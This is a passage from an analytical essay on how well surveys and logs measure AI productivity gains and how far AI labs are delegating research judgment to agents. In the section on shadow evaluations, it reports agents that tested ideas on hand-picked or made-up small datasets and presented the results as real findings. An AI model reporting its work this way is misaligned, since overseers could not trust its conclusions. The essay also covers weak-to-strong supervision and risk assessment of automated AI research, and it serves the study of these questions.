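The measured times were also self-reports, because developers recorded how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues could check these times against screen recordings, and they excluded tasks where the two differed by more than 20% from their analysis of how developers spent their time. So the trial mostly compared two kinds of self-report. People seem able to say roughly how long a task took soon after finishing it. Estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI is harder, because they never did it that way.

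AI may also make work feel easier without making it faster. In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. A developer who remembers the typing she avoided but forgets the waiting would overestimate how much time she saved. Some participants said that using AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

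The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among people who knew their projects extremely well, so it doesn't show that current coding agents slow anyone down. The gap between people's estimates and the measured results could persist with newer tools, but the evidence for it comes from one small study. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

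### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but ran into a different problem. Starting in August 2025, it gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. Tasks took those ten an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

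METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

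Withholding tasks from the experiment probably makes AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves her 18% of her time overall. If she withholds those two tasks, the experiment finds no saving.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to accept tasks they would dislike. Some ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

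Turning down paid work is better evidence that people value AI than saying so in a survey. But they may value it because it makes work less tiring or lets them skip the boring parts, even if it doesn't make them faster.

The same reluctance to work without AI may make survey answers less accurate. A developer who has used agents for everything since last year has to rely on old memories to estimate how fast she works without them, and experiments that could correct her estimate are getting harder to run.

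### Speed, output and value

Even people who judge time well may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more value they produced, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

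How much faster people work and how much more value they produce can differ when AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 116 hours without AI, so she could truthfully say she was 2.9 times as fast. But without AI she would never have built the dashboard, and would have spent all 40 hours on her ordinary work. She got 10% less of that done, and whether she produced more value depends on how useful the dashboard is.

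METR intended two of its value questions to be roughly equivalent, but respondents answered them noticeably differently. It also looked into seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was able to review public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates, which would mean people can learn to be more accurate. But it also considers other explanations, including that its staff overcorrected or do different work.

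The survey asked respondents what they would give up to keep AI, a question much like the one OpenAI asked its researchers. The median respondent would have given up an estimated 29% of their salary to keep it for a month, and some would have given up more than 100%. METR regards the answers as weak evidence.

Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. According to Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, they produced about four times as much as they would have with no AI. Anthropic asked them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most dashboards of the kind described above.

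Anthropic expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower". It explains in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the finer points of the question, and that METR had shown developers can overestimate such gains. It still finds the overall claim plausible. That seems reasonable, though "somewhat" is a guess. METR's trial can't be used to correct the estimate, because an error of 39 percentage points on two-hour tasks in 2025 doesn't imply any particular error in a reported fourfold gain in 2026.

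An increase in output can also overstate the increase in research progress. Anthropic gives a similar average, probably from the same poll, in its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It estimates that gains of this size would speed up its overall research progress less than twofold, partly because testing promising ideas also takes computing power.

### A survey that helped rule out a risk

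Anthropic has also used its staff's opinions to judge whether a model is dangerous. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and so posed a very low risk of catastrophe by that route. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

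METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey in detail. After its experience with the trials, METR doubts that people give calibrated answers about how AI affects their work, meaning answers whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. METR is especially doubtful when people have to guess the most that a model they barely know could do.

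The answer options were also too coarse at the low end. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%, although the two estimates have very different implications for safety.

METR thought the wording might also push people towards low answers. Respondents were told that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied a more capable model. Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they had meant, but not with the others. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them.

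These biases would make AI look less capable, whereas the developers in METR's trial overestimated how helpful it was. What people say about AI can't all be corrected in the same way, because the direction of the error depends on the question and on who is asking.

In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one never answered the question directly. METR wrote an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct this and to mention that the improvements were "modest". These changes would make the report describe the survey accurately, but they don't address whether the answers were calibrated. Anthropic comes closest to addressing that in the footnote to the March poll, where it accepts that developers can overestimate.

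METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, such as its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research.

### Misjudging who decided

All these studies concern how much AI helps people or what it could do. None tests whether people know which decisions AI made, and people who misjudge how much time it saves aren't necessarily as wrong about its decisions. Remembering who chose an approach should be easier than estimating time saved, which requires a developer to imagine doing the task without AI. But developers can't remember choices they never noticed, and timing their work wouldn't reveal those choices.

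Some evidence suggests that people credit AI with too much judgment. Anthropic's staff made several claims in their first weeks of using Mythos Preview that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, an apparent discovery by the model was "reliable execution of a human-specified approach".

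But Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on claims in the model's favour, so it had no way to find cases where a researcher took credit for an idea that came from Claude. It was also using the cases it did follow up to argue that the model hadn't crossed a risk threshold, and smaller contributions from Claude supported that argument.

People may also give AI too little credit if they don't think hard about what it produces. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in various office and professional jobs about 936 tasks in which they had used AI. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically, for example by setting clear goals, refining their prompts or checking the output against other sources. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were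 more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

Lee and colleagues accounted for the type of task and for personal characteristics such as age and occupation, but they still can't show that confidence caused people to think less. For example, someone who has checked fifty of an AI's meeting summaries and found no errors has good reason both to trust the next one and to skim it.

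The participants were also reporting on their own thinking. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe the thinking itself. They point out that a person who uses AI text without editing it may have judged it carefully and found nothing to change. Self-reports can sometimes capture this judgment, which a record of edits would miss.

If Lee and colleagues' finding also holds for AI researchers, self-reports could be least accurate where people delegate most, because a researcher who trusts her agent will look less closely at its work and notice fewer of its choices. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

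Some survey answers are less prone to these errors than others. An engineer knows fairly well whether she uses AI for deployment at all, because she knows whether she opened the tool. She may also be able to rank her tasks by how much she delegates, just as METR's developers could tell long tasks from short ones. The percentages of work that Anthropic's engineers said they could "fully delegate" are more doubtful, because each engineer had to imagine handing over work she still did and estimate its share of the total.

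### How to compare reported and logged decisions

METR (2026) ran a small comparison of self-reported time savings with estimates based on transcripts. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR divided this by the time staff had actually spent and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. It also asked several of them, around the end of the working day, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. All their answers were below the judge's estimate.

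METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit, so they don't show that the staff underestimated their gains. When METR compared the judge with 34 estimates by people, the judge had usually given the longer time. It also sometimes counted a task as successful when the user had given up, and it didn't allow for staff being faster than average at work they specialise in. A study of decisions would face the same difficulty, since an AI's reading of a log isn't a reliable check on what people report.

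A better design would use human annotators and ask about particular decisions. Sixty AI researchers could let a research team record their screens and collect their sessions with every AI tool they use, including chatbots. After each session, two annotators would pick out ten decisions, such as which checkpoints to test and what to do with failed runs. They would then separately mark each decision as the researcher's, the agent's, or the agent's suggestion that the researcher accepted. Five sessions per researcher would give 3,000 decisions. That is a lot of labelling but not unrealistic, since Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand.

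The researcher would first answer a typical survey question, such as what share of the choices about approach she had made. Then she would see the ten decisions and say who had made each, or that she hadn't known about it. The list should include a few plausible decisions that nobody made, to catch people who guess. Half the researchers could answer the same day and the rest a week later, which would help distinguish choices they never noticed from ones they forgot.

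Comparing answers decision by decision is important because errors can cancel out in the totals. If a researcher and the annotators both say she made seven of the ten decisions, she could still be wrong about four of the ten, having claimed two of the agent's decisions and credited the agent with two of hers.

The recordings would still miss decisions that people make away from their desks. Before opening the tool in a random half of sessions, researchers could write down what they had already decided. Writing a plan might lead them to decide more for themselves, and comparing the two halves would show whether it did. The team could also run Anthropic's decision classifier on the same sessions and check its results against the annotators'.

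Unlike METR's trials, this study wouldn't require anyone to work without AI, so it would avoid the refusals that undermined the follow-up. It would have to question the researchers themselves, because managers rarely know who chose the approach in someone else's session. METR does recommend asking managers about the value of AI, since they may be less biased.

AI companies are in the best position to compare people's reports of their AI use with logs because they already hold the logs, and Anthropic has linked survey answers to session records before. If researchers often claim an agent's choices as their own, surveys understate how much judgment they delegate. If they instead credit the agent with choices they made themselves, they keep more control than they think.

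## Is delegation spreading from execution into judgment?

Delegation is spreading into some parts of judgment. At Anthropic, which has published the most evidence, people increasingly let Claude choose how to reach a goal, and Claude's suggestions about what to do next in an investigation are getting better. But agents still interpret results poorly when they have no score to guide them, and people still choose the goals of almost all the research.

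In the benchmark investigation, the researcher chose a goal when she decided to look into the low score and a method when she picked the checkpoints. Repairing the scoring program was a next step, and deciding whether the model had lost a skill was an interpretation.

### Choosing a method

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to track the change over time. Anthropic presents it as a measure of "how much of AI R&D is performed by AI itself", which concerns labour more than decisions. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude models then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale.

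By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where AI leads, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So most of the work, at least 64%, was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

At AL3, the researcher might tell her agent to test six checkpoints with particular settings, then read the table of results herself and ask for a breakdown of the wrong answers. At AL4, she might write "find out why the score fell" and get back a diagnosis and a proposed fix. The agent would have chosen the method and several next steps and made a first interpretation of the results, while she set the goal and could still reject the diagnosis.

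But a task can also reach AL4 without much judgment, such as converting a dataset to a new format when there is only one sensible way to do it. The rise in AL4 work therefore includes both tasks where people delegated a real choice of method and tasks where there was little to choose.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the change, because the index measures how much work has passed a threshold. Suppose task levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. An average just under 3.7 would put about 26% of tasks at level 4 or above and 91% at level 3 or above, which matches the August figures. An average just over 2.8 would put about 1% at level 4 or above, as in February. On these assumptions, the average task moved up by less than one level in six months, which is still fast but a much smaller change than a 26-fold increase in AI-led research suggests.

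The use of July's records could also affect the result. If Claude rated February from the same list of tasks, the comparison would at least hold the mix of work constant. But a list from July includes work that people took on because agents had made it easy, and leaves out work they had dropped since February.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates the index to project that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. With only two data points, such projections can't be very precise. A straight line from February to August reaches 50% at AL4 in February 2027, while moving the bell curve above up at a steady rate reaches it by early November 2026. Both methods assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those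 already handed over. That seems doubtful, since people probably handed over the tasks that needed the least judgment first.

Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements, so later editions should show whether the rise continues. In early November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

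*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report, has separate evidence on whether engineers delegate the choice of method. Anthropic had Claude judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two or three days.

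The engineer in this example delegated nearly the whole method, but whether the jobs crashed was a clear test of success. Claude could try a bad idea and drop it when it failed, without anyone having to judge its reasoning.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the company's researchers. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

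The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64% (about 83). With so few cases, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the increase is about 1 to 25 percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately tested Opus 4.5 on moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of being better. The model's 51% score therefore doesn't show that it matched the researchers, and Anthropic says the comparison isn't like-for-like. In a footnote, Anthropic reports running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

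Real research includes both good and bad moves. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons after a researcher's bad move and 20% after a good one, over two thirds of the moves would have to be bad for it to win more than half overall. Few researchers make bad moves that often, so the results are compatible with people still being much better than the model at this kind of choice.

The judge also had hindsight about only one of the two options. It could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so any flaws that would have emerged in practice were missing from the comparison. A proposal to check the training data first, for example, might sound sensible and then waste two days. Anthropic's footnote test for bias in the judge makes it unlikely that the judge simply favoured Claude, but it doesn't rule out a bias based on how the session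 turned out. A judge that sided with the researcher when her session had gone well, and with the model when it hadn't, would produce the same pattern in both sets.

Neither problem easily explains why newer models did better, because every model faced the same 129 moments. But the test may have selected moments that were especially hard for the older model, Opus 4.5, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers were using Claude when they took these detours, and some were probably using Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had suggested or encouraged a detour, it would be likely to make the same mistake in the test, while a later model might not.

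The test also didn't measure whether the models could notice for themselves that an approach needed rethinking, which is much of the skill in a live session. Anthropic had already picked out the moment and asked the question.

Anthropic reasonably treats the result as an early signal that its models are improving at the judgment calls research depends on, but the result is much weaker evidence that researchers have delegated those calls. Researchers might never consult a model that chooses well in tests, or might follow one that chooses badly because they are busy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper that proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated in practice. It suggests measuring, for example, how researchers spend their time. For decisions about next steps, the equivalent would be a record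 of how often researchers asked Claude what to do and followed its advice, and how often Claude went ahead without asking.

### A project with a score to beat

In one project, agents made all of these choices themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other and tried again.

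Anthropic measured progress between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the weak model's performance on its own, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score was the fraction of the gap that a method recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week, which would be 64.6% accuracy in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4% accuracy, in a combined 800 hours of work that used about $18,000 of computing power.

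The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours together, and nobody knows what they would have found in 800. Still, the agents designed every experiment, and Anthropic says that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played."

People had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, so the agents never had to decide what would count as an answer. They also had little to interpret, because they could compare methods by their scores. The result didn't transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on models of the size it uses in its products. The agents had found methods that scored well, but the score was a proxy for a broader question, and people, not the agents, noticed the difference.

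### Two projects without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent does research when nobody provides a score. Researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to the NeurIPS conference agreed to let an agent work on the same research questions. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further credits for GPUs, and full access to the web. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

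The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

| | Weak-to-strong project | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | People | People |
| Who designed the experiments | Agents | Agents |
| How agents could judge their progress | A score that people had defined | Their own judgment and reviews by AI |
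| Outcome | Recovered 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers | The original authors rejected both papers |

Anthropic calls the weak-to-strong project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that an automatic check can verify. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents were free to try any method but could always tell whether it had worked. In most research, someone has to judge whether a method worked, and the shadow evaluations suggest that agents are bad at this.

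The main problem was how the agents tested their ideas and reported the results, not the ideas themselves. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken. One paper's best mark was for originality, 3 out of 4. But the agents then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, got negative results, and presented them as real findings. When a small test finds no effect, the reason is often just that the test was too small. The reviewers complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

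The agents also failed to act on criticism. Kirgis and colleagues told them to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent.

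This makes it harder to blame the result on the time limit. Six days is very short compared with the months the original authors spent, and most human teams would struggle to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper that quickly. But a researcher who knew her draft was failing would have used the remaining hours and money. Recognizing that work isn't good enough, and acting on that, is a large part of the judgment a supervisor relies on when she hands over a project.

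Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewers may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers, which had not spent months on a rival answer, reached the same verdict. The reviewers' preferences also have little to do with the papers' low marks for clarity or their failure to keep to the length limits.

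The small number of papers is a more serious limitation, because two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem isn't specific to one company's model or the software around it. But newer models have come out since. The result is best read as evidence that, in mid-2026, it was a mistake to delegate a whole research project to an agent and trust its conclusions.

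Some researchers were already delegating part of the interpretation of results. One Anthropic employee described people having the ideas while models "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Evaluating can mean running a standard test, which is execution, or deciding what to conclude about the idea, which is judgment. Researchers can easily delegate both at once, because an agent that runs an experiment will usually report a conclusion as well as the numbers.

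### Choosing goals

There is little evidence that AI companies let AI choose research goals. People chose the questions in the weak-to-strong project and in both shadow evaluations. Anthropic found no work at AL5, the level at which an agent identifies a problem and solves it without anyone asking. OpenAI's figures are at least consistent with this, since planning is a minimal share of what agents write. In June, Anthropic said large gaps remained in Claude's judgment when choosing goals, for engineering as well as research.

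METR's outside assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 reached a similar conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded after an 11-week investigation that people remained in control of the research and that the speed-up came largely from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR based its account of who does what partly on what Anthropic's staff told it, but its researchers also saw internal documents on autonomous research contributions.

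But the boundary between a goal and a method depends on the size of the task. Anthropic describes its employees progressing from fixing a broken button, to finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. For the person working on the network, speeding it up is the goal and checking the memory is part of the method. If she asks a junior colleague to check the memory, checking it becomes the colleague's goal.

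In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the overall problem, but the agents decided which hypotheses to pursue. A professor might have given a student any one of those hypotheses as a project, so the agents chose dozens of smaller goals. As people give agents larger tasks, they let the agents choose more of these goals, and can still truthfully say that people set the direction.

"People choose the goals" is a weaker reassurance than it seems, because it would still be true of a company whose staff chose three broad problems a year and left every smaller choice to agents. To tell how far delegation has gone, an outsider would need to know how broad the goals people set are, and whether they have become broader over time. None of the published measures track this.

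### Is research taste a lasting human advantage?

Anthropic says people have an advantage in research taste "for now". Researchers and companies disagree about whether people will keep this advantage, but they largely agree that people still have it, and the shadow evaluations support that.

One view is that taste may be a different kind of ability from those models have acquired so far. Anthropic considers a future in which more computing power and data can't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and AI progress stalls until someone finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the architecture that all current frontier models use. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but accepts that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgment.

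Kirgis and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. An agent can improve at a task by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score, but there is no score for which hypotheses are worth testing or what evidence would settle a question. Models have improved quickly on a fixed task that does have a score, in which Anthropic asks each model it releases to make some training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and less than a year later Mythos Preview achieved about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

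The opposing view is that models will learn taste as they have learned other skills. Anthropic points out that AI systems were once bad at explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and working out what people believe. It also cites the rise in scores on the next-step test.

The comparison with jokes is limited. Almost anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, which provides plenty of feedback to learn from, but a choice of research direction may take a year to prove wrong, and usually nobody tries the alternative. AI companies do have records of thousands of investigations, including what researchers tried and how it turned out. Anthropic built the next-step test from such records, and a company could also try to train a model on them. That seems more likely to work for the daily decisions in an investigation than for choosing which problems matter, where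 there are fewer examples and the results come later.

Anthropic also argues that AI could transform research even without good research taste. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. If choosing a direction is only a few percent of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research.

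Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes the other 95% ten times as fast. She would finish in 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 0.145 of the original time, or about 7 times as fast. Even if the other 95% took no time, she could work at most 20 times as fast, because she would still have to choose directions. This limit is known as Amdahl's law.

She assumes in this calculation that choosing a direction can be separated from everything else. The shadow evaluations suggest that this is often wrong. The agents struggled in the routine that Anthropic describes, when something broke and they had to decide whether to fix it, ignore it or start again. If those decisions also need taste, more of the work depends on people than the time they spend choosing a direction suggests.

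METR's findings are also hard to reconcile with the most optimistic version of the argument. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as developers have done before. Or progress may be limited by something that the extra output does little to speed up, such as computing power or human judgment. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, though it wasn't confident about this.

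Another round of shadow evaluations would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Kirgis and colleagues plan one with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the new agents kept making the same mistakes while their engineering improved, taste would look more like a separate ability. If the agents started abandoning bad ideas and running large enough tests, taste would look more like the skills models have already learned.

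However, companies may delegate decisions that require taste before anyone knows the answer. Anthropic says its staff and models now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. A researcher who has to choose among fifty proposals in an afternoon has an obvious reason to ask Claude for a shortlist.
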